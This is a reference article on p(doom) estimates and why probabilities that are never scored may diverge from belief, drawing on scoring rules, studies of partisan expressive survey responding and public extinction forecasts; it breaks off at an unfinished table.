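# Strategic and expressive reporting of probabilities that will never be scored

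## Why a stated probability can differ from a belief when nobody will check it

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(X) means "the probability of X". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, counts human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity and the collapse of civilisation among the usual meanings of "doom", and notes that there is no standard method for calculating the number. People consider how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard it will be to control and how well governments will cope, then settle on a percentage.

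The term began as an in-joke on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used it first, in a 2009 comment. By 2010 Tyler was using it to argue that an organisation that asks for donations to avert a catastrophe has a reason to promote a high figure, so anyone who wants the real one should ask somebody else. By the same reasoning, a company that sells AI has a reason to promote a low figure. The term became widely known in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and several famous researchers began to warn of the risks. Company heads, Nobel laureates and podcasters have since given their numbers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads work at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

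Two people can give different figures because they have different events in mind. King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists several: that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, that people die shortly after somebody builds an AI as capable as a human, or shortly after somebody builds one far more capable. A person could sincerely give 2% for the first and 60% for the last. In 2023, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave about 50% to humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI but only about 20% to an AI takeover, and a headline has room for only one of those figures.

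Even if everyone agreed on the event and the deadline, the stated number might not match what the speaker thinks. It matters a good deal here that nobody will ever score the answer.

### What a score does for honesty

Weather forecasters state probabilities too, and the weather soon shows how they did. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described an old trouble at the US Weather Bureau. Forecasters who knew how their superiors would mark them were tempted into "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather. Brier proposed a score that removes the temptation. Take the stated probability of rain, subtract 1 if it rained or 0 if it stayed dry, and square the result. The average over many forecasts is the forecaster's score, and low is good. (Brier added up the squares for "rain"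 and "no rain", so the original scale runs from 0 to 2. The version in common use counts only one of them and runs from 0 to 1.)

Take a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 10%.

- If she states 10%, her penalty is 0.81 if it rains and 0.01 if it does not. She expects 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09.
- If she states 30% to be on the safe side, she expects 0.1 × 0.49 + 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.13.
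- If she states 0% to sound decisive, she expects 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.10.

If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports r, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when r equals p, so an honest report has the lowest expected penalty whatever the forecaster believes. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". A *proper scoring rule* is any rule for grading forecasts under which forecasters expect the best score by stating the probability they believe.

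The result holds only for people who want the highest expected reward and neither fear nor enjoy risk, as Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of ways to get honest answers when nobody can verify them. But the check need not be certain, because a small chance of a check shrinks all the expected penalties by the same factor and doesn't change the best answer. Someone who asks experts which of ten studies would replicate needs only some chance of repeating one of them.

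Extinction forecasts fail even that requirement. Lehmann describes a manager who asks an employee for the chance that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay her for accuracy when the quarter ends. If the firm fails, nobody pays, so the employee does best to answer zero, whatever she believes. Under Brier's rule, the only penalty she can receive is the one for the firm surviving, which is the square of her stated probability, r², and is smallest at zero. Human extinction poses the same problem. A prize that only survivors could collect would push every forecaster towards zero, so it would be worse than no prize. Many p(doom) figures also have no deadline, or have one that falls after the speaker's death.

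A p(doom) is an *unscored probability*, meaning that nobody will ever use an outcome to reward or penalise the person who stated it. People often state such probabilities in everyday life. For example, a woman might tell a friend that there was a 70% chance she would have been happier in another career.

A forecaster with a good record on other questions may well keep her habit of not overclaiming when she gives a probability that will never be scored, though nobody can measure how much of the habit carries over. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against the use of p(doom), discusses superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. When a superforecaster gives a ceasefire 17%, the number is useful because she has said 17% about hundreds of other things and roughly 17% of them happened. No comparable run of extinctions exists, so the essay concludes that her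 record tells us nothing about her p(doom). That conclusion seems too strong if her habit of not overclaiming carries over even in part.

The same essay also argues that a claim no event could correct has no content as a statement about the world. It contrasts p(doom) with the mortality figures of John Graunt, a London merchant. In 1662 Graunt calculated from parish records that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six, and the next year's records could have proved him wrong. Even if the essay is right and a p(doom) is only a statement about the speaker's state of mind, that statement can still be true or false.

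Some substitutes for a proper score reward people by comparing their answers with other people's answers instead of with the truth. Lehmann reviews more than 25 of them. The simplest pays people for agreeing, so a person who recognises the animal in a photograph as an Iberian lynx will write only "lynx", because that is what the others will write. A better version pays people for predicting the answers of a skilled group. In a trial with 1,284 online participants, this produced significantly more accurate forecasts than merely asking did. Lehmann nonetheless finds the evidence for these methods sparse and mostly weak, largely because respondents cannot follow how the payments work. Nobody applies the methods to a figure that a guest gives on a podcast.

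### A small model of an unscored report

The following model is this reference's own illustration. It is not a finding, and its numbers come from no data.

A speaker believes a probability p and reports a probability r. She gains b for each unit by which her report is higher. This b might stand for attention, donations or a new law that she wants. If she would rather calm people down, or sell them something, b is negative. Against this she loses (w + c)(r − p)², where w is the weight of scoring and c is the discomfort of saying what she does not believe. The square is the same one that appears in the Brier score: it is the extra penalty that a scored forecaster expects from leaving her belief. Her total is

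b·r − (w + c)(r − p)².

Raising the report a little brings in b and costs 2(w + c)(r − p). She stops where the two are equal, so her best report is

r = p + b / (2(w + c)).

Let her believe 10%, and let c be 0.25.

| What the speaker gains from a higher number | Report with scoring (w = 1) | Report without scoring (w = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0.1 (wants to alarm) | 14% | 30% |
| b = 0 (no stake) | 10% | 10% |
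| b = −0.02 (wants to reassure) | 9.2% | 6% |

Removing the score makes the distortion five times as large, from 4 points to 20 in the top row and from 0.8 to 4 in the bottom row. The factor is the same in both rows because it depends only on w and c. The arithmetic gives no reason to suspect a high number more than a low one.

A speaker who believes 10% and has b = −0.1 would report minus 10% under the formula. In practice she stops at zero, so she distorts her belief by only 10 points, while an equally motivated alarmist distorts his by 20. Anyone who measures exaggeration in percentage points will therefore tend to find more of it among people who give high figures, even if the reassuring speaker has hidden all of her fear.

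A speaker with no stake reports her belief whether or not anyone keeps score. A speaker who strongly dislikes misstatement comes very close to doing the same. With b = 0.1 and no scoring, raising c from 0.25 to 2 lowers the report from 30% to 12.5%. The absence of a score is therefore no evidence that a given speaker is insincere, and means only that her honesty depends on c alone.

The model also shows that the result about small chances of a check holds only for people who care about nothing except the reward. When b is included, the size of w matters, and a small chance of scoring (w = 0.05) lowers the alarmist's report only from 30% to about 27%. The model leaves out the audience. Listeners who expect inflation will discount what they hear, and a speaker who foresees this may inflate further or give up.

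### Five things a number may be

Speakers often lack a definite belief p or don't know what it is, contrary to what we have assumed so far. When someone answers "20%", the number may be a settled belief, an answer constructed on the spot, a feeling expressed as a number, a signal of group membership or an attempt to persuade. It can be several of these at once, and the speaker may not know which.

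In the simplest case, a stated probability reports a settled belief. A commuter who has taken the same train for years says that it runs late one day in five, and would give the same estimate next month, to a stranger, or in different words. Some people have thought about AI risk long enough to hold a p(doom) in this way. A stable answer suggests a settled belief but does not prove one, because people can also repeat a slogan consistently.

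Most people have never needed a probability of human extinction until someone asks them for one. Lehmann observes that reporting a belief accurately takes effort, and that respondents who earn nothing for that effort have no reason to make it. They will still give an answer, just as people stopped in the street will give a figure for the share of the national budget that goes on foreign aid. The *elicitation format*, or how the question is asked, easily sways such answers. It includes the wording, the scale, the examples shown, the order of the questions and any promise of anonymity. For example, people answer "Will you be five minutes late or ten?" differently from "How late will you be?"

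An improvised answer can also favour the speaker's own side. A football supporter asked whether his team's defender committed a foul might remember that the defender touched the ball but forget that he also tripped the opponent. This is called *congenial inference*, which means forming an answer on the spot from considerations that suit one's side, without knowing that one is doing so. The supporter is therefore not lying.

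*Response substitution* means answering a question one would rather have been asked, such as "how worried are you?" instead of "how likely is it?" A nervous passenger in bad turbulence might say the plane has a fifty-fifty chance of crashing, yet board another plane the next week. The stated probability reflects the passenger's fear more accurately than the odds of a crash. Substitution can also produce very low answers, as when someone tired of hearing about AI says "zero" mostly to express frustration.

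Another reason is *expressive responding*, which means giving an answer that shows loyalty or feeling more strongly than the person's underlying perceptions warrant. For example, a fan might say that her team is certain to win the league but decline to bet on it. The Cosmos Institute essay observes that some people adopt the vocabulary of p(doom) to signal that they belong to the group that uses it. Giving a figure of zero can likewise signal membership of a rival group.

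Groups also affect answers through fear of disapproval. *Social desirability bias* is the shift in answers that comes from wanting to look good to whoever may see them, as when patients tell a dentist they floss more often than they do. *Preference falsification* is publicly stating a view that differs from one's private view because of social pressure, as when an employee praises the boss's plan in a meeting and complains about it at home. If enough colleagues do this, the result is *pluralistic ignorance*, in which most members of a group misjudge what most of the others privately think. It also occurs when every student in a lecture hall is lost but nobody raises a hand, so each concludes that the rest have understood. The students are wrong in their *second-order beliefs*, which are beliefs about what other people believe.

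Finally, people may give a *strategic report*, a number chosen for its effect on the audience or on the speaker's standing. A builder who expects a job to take two weeks says three, so that the customer will be pleased when he finishes early. The builder is also *misreporting*, which means knowingly stating something other than what he believes. Researchers use the term "partisan cheerleading" for misreporting to support a political party, as when a voter knows that unemployment fell under the other side but tells the interviewer that it rose. A report can also be strategic without being a misreport. A researcher whose honest view is "somewhere between 5% and 30%" may say 30% to a senator and 5% to an investor without stating anything she disbelieves.

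Economists use the term *cheap talk* for statements that a speaker can make at no expense and a listener cannot check, when the two may have different aims. The standard theory describes how much the listener can still learn from such statements. An example is a seller's assurance that an old car has never given trouble, if the buyer has no way to find out. Lehmann distinguishes such cases from the ones that payment schemes can handle, because an adviser who cares about the decision itself has a motive that the payments do not address. People who state a p(doom) in public usually have such a motive, because they care what governments and companies will do about AI.

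Researchers can tell these explanations apart because they predict different things. Anonymity should change the answers of people who fear disapproval but have little effect on people who made up an answer on the spot. Rewording the question should change those improvised answers but leave answers based on settled beliefs roughly the same. Paying for accuracy should lead people who misreport to state their real beliefs. It should not change the answers of people who reached a congenial conclusion in good faith, unless the money makes them think harder. Nobody can pay for accuracy about extinction, so experiments with payment have had to use questions whose answers someone can look up.

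## Partisan answers to factual questions, with and without payment

Researchers have studied expressive answers most thoroughly among supporters of the two main American parties. Democrats and Republicans often answer factual questions differently, even on matters with official figures, such as unemployment or war casualties. In 1988, at the end of Ronald Reagan's Republican presidency, a survey asked whether unemployment had got better or worse since 1980. It had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5%. More than 80% of strong Republicans said it had got better, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. Prior, Sood and Khanna describe this case in *You Cannot be Serious* (2015), along with the reverse pattern in 1996, when the Democrat Bill Clinton was president and the budget deficit was falling sharply. Only 25% of Republicans reported the fall, compared with 39% of Democrats.

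Political scientists long took such gaps as real differences in belief. *The American Voter*, a classic study from 1960, described party loyalty as a "perceptual screen" through which people tend to see what favours their side. A rival view is that many respondents know the correct answers about the economy, or could easily work them out, but answer to show support for their party. An ordinary survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because a wrong answer has no consequences for the respondent.

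### Paying for correct answers

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues paid people for correct answers in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015). In a 2013 working paper of the same title, they had already worked out what payment should and should not change.

In their model a question has two possible answers, one that flatters Democrats and one that flatters Republicans. A respondent values an answer more the likelier she thinks it is to be true. A payment for correct answers, I, adds to that value in proportion. If the answer flatters her own party, she also gets a bonus k, the pleasure of cheering. The total is

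(1 + I) × (the probability that the answer is true) + k,

where k counts only for the flattering answer.

Suppose a Democrat thinks the flattering answer has a 30% chance of being true. Without payment, that answer is worth 0.3 + k to her and the other is worth 0.7, so she gives the flattering answer if k is above 0.4. With a payment of I = 1, the values become 0.6 + k and 1.4, so she gives it only if k is above 0.8. The payment therefore changes the answer of anyone with the same belief whose k is between 0.4 and 0.8.

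Payment does not change a Democrat's answer if she sincerely believes the flattering one, or if she has no idea which is right. In the second case, both answers seem equally likely to her, so she expects the same payment from either, and even a tiny k leads her to choose the one that favors her party. A gap that remains after payment is introduced could therefore come from real disagreement or from ignorance. To tell these apart, the researchers added a payment for "don't know". If that option is worth 1.25 to the Democrat who has no idea, and the flattering answer is worth 1 + k, she will admit her ignorance unless k is above 0.25.

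The first experiment ran in October 2008 as part of a national internet survey, and the analysis covered 419 Democrats and Republicans. Participants had 20 seconds to answer each of twelve questions. Half were told that each correct answer would enter them in a draw for a $200 gift certificate, which the researchers estimated made a correct answer worth about 17 cents. The researchers scored each answer on a scale from the most Republican response to the most Democratic one. The average Democrat and the average Republican were 11.8% of the scale apart without payment and 5.3% apart with it, a reduction of 55%. Two of the questions, on the price of gold and the date of Bangladesh's independence, were included to detect people who looked up answers. Paid participants did no better on these than unpaid ones.

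The 55% figure is probably too high, because it covers only the eight questions on which the unpaid group showed a statistically significant gap. Some gaps in any group are large by chance, so questions chosen for their large gaps in the unpaid group will tend to show smaller gaps in the paid group even if payment has no effect. The second experiment avoids this problem because the researchers chose its questions using answers people gave before anyone mentioned payment.

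That experiment ran in 2012 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. One group received a flat 50 cents, and another received between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer. A third group had the same offer and could also earn a fifth to a third of that amount by choosing "don't know". The partisan gap was 14.5% of the scale in the first group, 5.8% in the second and 2.8% in the third. On a question about how unemployment had changed under George W. Bush, these estimates imply that Democrats and Republicans differed by about 0.9 percentage points on the flat fee, 0.4 when paid for correct answers, and 0.2 when also paid for "don't know".

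Nearly half of the answers in the third group were "don't know". Participants answered by moving a slider that covered a fifth of the scale, so a blind guess had about a one-in-five chance of earning the full payment. People who chose "don't know" for a fifth of the payment must therefore have had little confidence in any answer. Yet *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (Bullock and Lenz, 2019), a review of the field, reports that when "don't know" earned nothing, it made up only 15% of answers. It seems that many people know that they don't know and give a partisan answer anyway. The researchers put every "don't know" at the same point on the scale for both parties, which automatically narrowed the gap, so the 80% reduction does not mean that the parties came to agree on the facts.

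The unpaid answers also partly reflected how people meant to vote. In the 2008 experiment, unpaid participants whose answers were one standard deviation more Democratic were 22 percentage points more likely to intend to vote for Barack Obama. Among paid participants, the difference was only 13 points.

Prior and colleagues had run a similar test on national samples in 2004 and 2008. They asked five economic questions in each survey and paid some respondents for each correct answer, $1 in 2004 and $2 in 2008. They counted how often people's mistakes suited their party. Because the president was a Republican, guessing too low on unemployment was a congenial error for Republicans and an uncongenial one for Democrats. Among unpaid partisans, 39.6% of answers were congenial errors and 28.1% were uncongenial, a difference of 11.5 points. Payment cut the difference to 6.1 points.

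In 2008 another third of the respondents got no money but read a short message about the purpose of the questions, which asked them to "answer these questions as accurately as you can". The message reduced partisan bias about as much as paying $2 an answer, but the share of correct answers hardly changed, from 33.2% to 33.5%. Errors that favoured the respondent's party fell, while errors that went against it rose. Respondents were probably still guessing, with less of a lean towards their party, rather than revealing correct answers they had been hiding.

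| Experiment | Inducement | Gap without it | Gap with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullock and colleagues, 2008 | Draw for a $200 certificate | 11.8 | 5.3 | 55% |
| Bullock and colleagues, 2012 | 10 cents to $1 per correct answer | 14.5 | 5.8 | 60% |
| Bullock and colleagues, 2012 | The same, plus payment for "don't know" | 14.5 | 2.8 | about 80% |
| Prior and colleagues, 2004 and 2008 | $1 or $2 per correct answer | 11.5 | 6.1 | 47% |
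| Prior and colleagues, 2008 | Appeal for accuracy, no money | 9.9 | 3.4 | 66% |

The gaps in the first three rows are percentages of the answer scale. The gaps in the last two rows are congenial errors minus uncongenial errors, in percentage points.

### Why the average effect is smaller

Two decades after the first of these experiments, Matthew Graham, a political scientist at Temple University, analysed the raw data from 44 American studies with the same method for the *American Political Science Review*. The data include about 250,000 answers from 71,000 people. The average gap between the parties was 19% of the scale in the untreated groups and 14% in the groups that received payment or another treatment meant to discourage expressive answers. The typical treatment thus removed about a quarter of the gap, whereas treatments in the early experiments had removed half or more.

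Part of the difference comes from the mix of treatments. Graham's average includes several techniques that had little effect, such as asking people to be honest. The 23 treatments that paid for correct answers removed about a third of the gap.

Some of the remaining difference comes from reporting the effects as percentages. Those 23 payment treatments reduced the gap by about 6 points on the scale on average, and payment in the 2008 experiment reduced it by 6.5. But the early experiments started from gaps of 12 to 15 points, so a similar reduction in points was a larger share of the gap.

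The early experiments also relied heavily on economic questions, where the evidence for expressive answers is among the strongest. Later researchers added questions about COVID-19 and the make-up of the parties, and found little expressive responding on those topics. It is hard to say how much of the contrast is due to topic, because 29 of the 44 studies cover only one topic and few compare techniques. The estimate of a quarter may also be too low, since a weak treatment leaves some expressive responding in place.

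Graham also found that, across questions, the correlation between the average Democrat's answer and the average Republican's was 0.81 without treatment and 0.86 with it. Republicans mostly gave high answers where Democrats did, even on questions that researchers had picked because they suspected bias. Readers who have heard only about the rumours and scandals would probably expect far less agreement.

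### Misreporting or congenial inference

When payment narrows a partisan gap, it may have stopped people from misreporting, or it may have led them to guess more even-handedly. In an example from Prior and colleagues, a Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate remembers that the president is a Republican and infers, as suits her politics, that the rate must be high. If she is offered a dollar, she may search her memory a little longer and come up with a less convenient answer. Bullock and Lenz call this pair of explanations "something like an empiricist's nightmare". Under both, the paid answer is less partisan, so the survey data look the same.

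Another possible explanation for partisan answers involves no bias towards one's own side. A respondent asked about inflation under Reagan may remember only that he was a Republican. If she thinks Republicans manage the economy well, her best guess is that inflation fell. Payment may still change her answer by making her doubt that rule of thumb.

The distinction matters because a person who misreports has a different answer in mind and can act on it when she votes, while a person who makes a congenial inference has only the answer she gave and may well reason the same way when voting. But both explanations imply that surveys exaggerate how much party loyalty distorts what people notice and remember.

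Researchers have also looked at who responds to treatment. If either explanation is right, strong partisans should give more expressive answers than weaker ones, and so should educated people, who are more likely to know which answer helps their party. In Graham's pooled data, treatment reduced the gap by 17% among people who lean towards a party, 27% among weak partisans and 21% among strong ones, with no clear trend. The effects were slightly smaller among more educated people. Prior and colleagues, however, had found that money and appeals worked mainly on people who knew a lot about politics. Both results can be right, because education is only a rough measure of political knowledge, but the pooled data don't strongly support either explanation.

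Two studies have better designs for separating misreporting from congenial inference. Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood let people read a question before telling them about the payment, so that they had time to infer a congenial answer and the money mainly discouraged misreporting. This works only for the first question, because participants expect payment after that. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar let participants choose which sources to consult before answering. Payment did not change their choices, which is evidence against one form of congenial inference, the selective search for convenient facts.

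### What each of the other techniques can separate

Payment may also lead people to look up answers online, although this matters less when researchers compare two parties, because cheating moves both towards the same correct answer. Distrust of the official answer is a more awkward problem. A respondent who thinks the government invents its unemployment figures may report the official number for the money while still believing something else. Researchers have therefore looked for techniques that don't require them to announce what counts as correct.

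The simplest method is to ask people to be honest. A request gives them no reason to look anything up and doesn't hint at which answer the researcher prefers, but its effect is weak. The appeal in the 2008 survey worked as well as money, but Bullock and Lenz report that brief requests had no clear effect in other experiments, and the average effect across Graham's studies was about 2 points of the scale. When a request does change answers, it may have stopped people from misreporting or only made them think harder. The wording probably matters, since "be accurate" encourages more thought than "be honest" does.

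Another approach is to let people first say what they would rather talk about. In an example from the marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker, some customers of a restaurant with good food and terrible service will mark the food down to punish the service if they are asked only about the food. They rate the food higher if they can rate the service too. Omer Yair and Gregory Huber applied the idea to the finding that Americans rate supporters of the other party as less attractive. The difference shrank when people could first rate the person's values, although Graham's reanalysis found little effect in their data as a whole.

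This technique, known as asking the unasked question, leaves any motive for biased reasoning in place, so a change in the answers suggests misreporting. But the extra question may also change answers by reminding people of things they would not have thought of, or by showing them that the researcher means the main question more narrowly than they had assumed. The technique also depends on the researcher guessing the right sentiment. Five articles have used it on partisan answers, and Graham found consistent evidence of expressive responding in only one.

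*List experiments* hide each person's answer even from the researcher. One group sees, say, four harmless statements and reports only how many it agrees with. A second group does the same with those four plus the sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 1.2 statements on average and the second with 1.6, then about 40% of people agree with the sensitive statement. Researchers compare this figure with the share who agree when asked directly. Anonymity is unlikely to make people think harder, so a difference suggests misreporting. The political scientist Adam Berinsky used this method to study the false rumour that Obama is a Muslim. He found that 44% of Republicans agreed with it when asked directly, compared with an estimated 37% in the list experiment.

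A difference of that size could be chance, because list experiments produce very imprecise estimates. Graham found no convincing sign of expressive responding in any of the experiments. List experiments can also fail to detect expressive responding when it occurs. Bullock and Lenz point out that some people may endorse a rumour only for show and stop endorsing it under anonymity, while others believe it but admit this only under anonymity. If the two groups are equally large, the list experiment and the direct question give the same result.

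The clearest case of misreporting comes from a survey about two photographs. The crowd at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 was far smaller than the one at Obama's in 2009, but Trump said it was larger. While the dispute was in the news, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people a photograph of each crowd and asked which had more people in it. About 15% of Republicans chose the obviously smaller crowd, compared with 4% of Democrats. (By vote, the figures were 15% of Trump voters and 2% of Hillary Clinton voters.) Respondents could answer correctly just by looking at the photographs. If the Democrats' 4% is the rate of careless answers, then about 11% of Republicans saw the right answer and gave the wrong one.

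This technique requires a belief so implausible that researchers can assume nobody holds it. Such beliefs are rare, and both studies that have used the technique relied on the same crowds. The result also doesn't show that confident people often say the opposite of what they think. Bullock and Lenz suspect that this is unusual, mainly because people seldom hold confident beliefs about political facts.

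*External validation* compares what people say with a record of what they did. After Republican politicians attacked postal voting in 2020, Enrijeta Shino and two colleagues asked registered voters in Florida how they usually voted and checked the answers against official files. A sizeable share of the Republicans who usually voted by post said they usually voted in person. Some may have forgotten and given the answer that suited them. Graham therefore kept only people who had used the same voting method in four consecutive elections, who were less likely to have forgotten, and still found strong evidence of expressive responding.

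### Beliefs that hardly move

Researchers have looked for pretence in answers about several of the most notorious political claims and found very little. Berinsky offered some participants the chance to finish a survey five minutes early if they said that Obama was not a Muslim. Among Republicans, 42% of those who got the offer still said that he was, compared with 44% of those who didn't. Another experiment, which offered some people money and others a shorter interview, suggests that five minutes may have been worth about $3, more than most of the cash payments described above. Bullock and Lenz warn that this comparison is shaky and that nobody knows how strong the incentive was.

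Belief in the false claim that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election has been tested more thoroughly. Commentators had wondered whether Republicans who endorsed the claim were only showing support for Trump. Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, tried four techniques to find out, in surveys from November 2020 to September 2021.

- An honesty request had almost no effect on Republicans, even when it came with a remark that people sometimes choose answers they don't believe.
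- A list experiment put the share of Republicans who believed the claim at 52.7%, against 55.0% for the direct question, well within the range of chance.
- Some participants could first say how much fraud they thought there had been, or whether electing Joe Biden was the wrong decision. Neither question made Republicans less likely to endorse the claim.
- In late November 2020, 26.6% of Republicans predicted that Trump would be president on 21 January. When they then chose a ticket for a $100 draw that would pay out only if their prediction came true, 20.9% chose Trump.

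The last result was the only statistically significant sign of expressive responding among Republicans. About a fifth of those who had predicted a Trump presidency gave up that prediction when money was at stake. In July 2021 the researchers repeated the test with a rumour that Trump would return to office by the end of August. Among Republicans, 14.9% of those who simply answered predicted his return, as did 14.5% of those who chose a ticket for a $500 draw.

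Bets on future events can work even with people who think every official source is lying, because they can still see who is president. But such a bet measures a related belief, since someone can be certain of the fraud and still doubt that the courts would act on it. Graham and Yair also found that people who sincerely believed the claim were not always sure of it. About half of the Republicans who endorsed it said it was definitely true, and the other half said only that it was probably true.

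Graham used the same method on the economy, the topic on which payment had worked best. After Trump returned to office in 2025, Republicans became much more positive about the economy and Democrats much more negative, which looked like partisan cheering. For *Expressive Responding and the Economy*, published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, Graham asked more than 2,800 adults in April and May 2025 to predict growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet released (Dolan 2025, *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*). Some could earn $2 for a correct prediction. The gap between the parties was 0.44 standard deviations without payment and 0.38 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

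Paid participants spent longer on the questions and looked up more information, but the gap stayed about the same. Graham had also asked people to write down their thoughts before answering, and the paid group's reasoning was no more balanced. The payment did increase effort, so it is harder to dismiss the result as a failed treatment. The reduction of about 14% is smaller than the average across the 44 studies, but one experiment can't rule out a modest effect. Graham told Dolan that about 40% of the published estimates in this literature show no significant effect, and that more such results have probably gone unpublished.

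Malka and Adelman (2022), in *Expressive Survey Responding*, conclude more broadly from studies of this kind that the evidence that people answer insincerely on divisive matters is limited and ambiguous. They argue that where a treatment does change what people say about the facts, people were often using those facts only as interchangeable justifications for a loyalty that does not change. A voter who gives up one complaint about the economy for a dollar will find another and vote the same way. Researchers had called insincere answers good news for democracy, reasoning that people who secretly know the truth can act on it, but this no longer holds if loyalty drives their behaviour.

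Some evidence from behaviour fits this view. Bullock and Lenz cite research showing that Republicans were less likely to enrol in insurance under Obama's health law, and that managers of investment funds favoured companies run by people of their own party, which lowered their returns. But such choices may reflect dislike of the other side more than beliefs about facts. An earlier finding that people spend more after their party wins an election turned out to rest mostly on odd data from one state in one year.

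Graham accepts that whatever drives expressive answers may also affect political judgments outside surveys, but objects to counting people as believers because they behave like believers. If the aim is to measure a belief, people who don't hold it should not be counted, however they vote. That seems right for finding out whether a stated probability reflects what the speaker believes, though Malka and Adelman's point still matters for predicting what the speaker will do.

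### Techniques that remain when nobody can score the answer

Payment for accuracy has produced the most evidence of expressive answers, but researchers cannot use it for forecasts of human extinction. Asking about implausible beliefs would not help either, because no percentage is as visibly wrong as saying that the smaller of two photographed crowds is the larger, and no official file records what probability a person privately holds. Researchers could let people bet on a nearer event, such as what AI systems will be able to do in two years. But as with the bets on Trump's return, a sincere answer about that event would not show what the person thinks about extinction.

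In the payment experiments, people who chose "don't know" when it paid mostly gave a substantive answer when it didn't. So if few people answer "don't know" in an unpaid survey about extinction, that is poor evidence that the others had an answer in mind before they were asked. Paying only for "don't know" would not fix this, because even people with a firm view would take the money.

Researchers can use honesty requests unchanged for probabilities that will never be scored, because the requests don't depend on the truth ever coming out. But their average effect is only about 2 points, so finding no change would be weak evidence that the original answers were sincere. The mean could also stay the same if a request led alarmed people to lower their numbers and dismissive people to raise theirs. The partisan studies avoid this problem by working out in advance which answer suits which party.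 Researchers studying extinction estimates would need to divide people into camps before asking, for instance by whether they want AI development to slow down.

List experiments can also be used if the researcher turns the probability into a statement such as "I think the chance that AI causes human extinction is above 10%", but they need very large samples. Graham and Yair surveyed 2,064 Republicans, and the standard error of the difference between their list and direct questions was still 5 percentage points. With 500 respondents it would be about 10, so even a 15-point gap between public and private answers might be due to chance. A list experiment also estimates only the share of a group that agrees, so it cannot show whether a particular scientist or company head believes the number he gives.

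Researchers can add a separate question about what people may be using their answers to express. This costs almost nothing and requires only small changes to an ordinary survey, but the researcher has to guess what people want to express. When people are asked for the chance of human extinction, the obvious guess is that they want to say how worried they are.

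## Members of the public asked for the chance of human extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For four months, 169 superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons debated threats to humanity online and put probabilities on them. For comparison, the institute also put the extinction questions to 912 college graduates. When it later asked the same group in a different format, the median answer was several hundred thousand times lower.

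### The two sets of answers

In the first survey, where people answered in percent, the median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lie between the superforecasters' and the specialists'. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, recalled wondering whether his team had learned anything from the tournament that it could not have learned from random people on the internet.

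In the follow-up, the researchers first showed people ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Group and format | Extinction by 2100, any cause | Extinction by 2100, caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
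| Superforecasters, percent | 1% | 0.38% |
| Specialists, percent | 6% | 3% |
| Public, percent | 5% | 2% |
| Public, "1 in X" after examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's first median for extinction, 5%, is 750,000 times its second, 1 in 15 million. For AI, the first median, 2%, is 600,000 times the second, 1 in 30 million. With 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and a government that took it literally would drop nearly everything else to deal with it. A chance of 1 in 15 million amounts to about 530 expected deaths, and a government that took that literally would treat extinction as a lower priority than lightning.

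The ratio between the answers to the two questions hardly changed. When people answered in percent, the median for AI was two fifths of the median for all causes, and in the follow-up it was half. This is only a hint, because a ratio of two medians can differ from the typical person's own ratio. But it fits people having some idea of how AI compares with other dangers and almost no idea of how big any of them is.

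### What changed between the surveys

The scale and the examples changed together, and either could have lowered the answers.

Percentages in everyday life mostly run from 1 to 99. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may write 1%, because that is about the smallest percentage she uses. To express 1 in 15 million, she would have to write 0.0000067%. Odds of one in a million are familiar from lotteries, and someone answering in the form "1 in X" can easily add zeros to X.

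The examples might teach people what small probabilities look like, which was the institute's aim, but they might also suggest what sort of answer the researchers expect. Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues showed in *Response Scales* (1985) how much people infer from the options they are given. They asked German adults how much television they watched a day. When the options ranged from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", 16% of people reported more than two and a half hours. When the lowest option was "up to two and a half hours", 38% reported more than that. People apparently took the middle of the list to be normal and placed themselves near it. A list of examples that reaches down to 1 in 10 million may likewise make 1 in 1,000 look alarmist.

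In the follow-up, people who had already said 5% saw a lesson on rare events and then the same question again. They could also reasonably conclude that the researchers thought their first answer was too high.

The institute later tried a list without the rarest examples. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that several people simply chose the lowest probability left on it. The scale had not changed, so the examples affected at least these people's answers. Karger could not tell whether they were bad at judging small probabilities or just meant that the risk was very low. In the second case, a respondent's "1 in 10 million" means "as low as your list goes" and should not be used in calculations.

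To separate the scale from the examples, researchers would need to vary one at a time, with fresh people in each condition. Six conditions would do it:

| Examples shown first | Answer in percent | Answer as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
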